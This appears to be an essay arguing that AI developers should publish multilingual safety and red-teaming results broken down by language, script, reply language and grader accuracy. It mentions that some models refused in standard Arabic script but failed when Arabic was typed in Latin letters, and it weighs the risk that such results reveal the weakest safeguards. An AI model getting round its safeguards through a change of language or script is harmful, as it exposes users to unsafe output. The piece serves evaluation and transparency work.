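A claim that a developer has tested a model in 30 languages could mean 14 machine-translated prompts in each or several thousand native ones. At a minimum, readers need the names of the languages, yet Yong and colleagues found that half of the English-only safety papers do not identify English as the language studied. Readers also need to know which languages the product supports but the developer did not test.

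For each language, the developer should give the number of different prompts and how it obtained them. It should also report harmful, refused and unclear answers separately, along with results on closely matched harmless requests. For single requests to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic published only an average over all the languages, which can't show any of this.

A red-teaming report should also say which language the model replied in. One model in the institutes' exercise answered more than 75% of Telugu prompts in English. One of the models answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin another 42% of the time. Many of those answers were safe, but they are weak evidence of how a model behaves when it writes in Telugu or Cantonese, and some users couldn't read them.

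Labels such as "Arabic" or "Hindi" can also be too broad, because people often mix two languages in one message or type Arabic in Latin letters. Yong and colleagues describe research in which models that were safe in standard Arabic script failed when the Arabic was written in Latin letters. A developer that tested only formal Arabic should say so.

If a model graded the answers, the share of human-confirmed failures it caught in each language matters more than its overall agreement with people. The developer should also give the date and the exact versions of the model and the test, since revising the prompts can change a model's scores even when the model stays the same.

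The main objection to publishing results by language is that they also show people which safeguards are weakest. This risk is real but probably modest, since anyone who wants to misuse a model can try several languages in an afternoon. Without published results, an ordinary Hausa speaker has no easy way to find out how reliable the model is. If a weakness is severe, the developer can fix it before publishing, or give the details to a government institute and publish only a warning for that language in the meantime.
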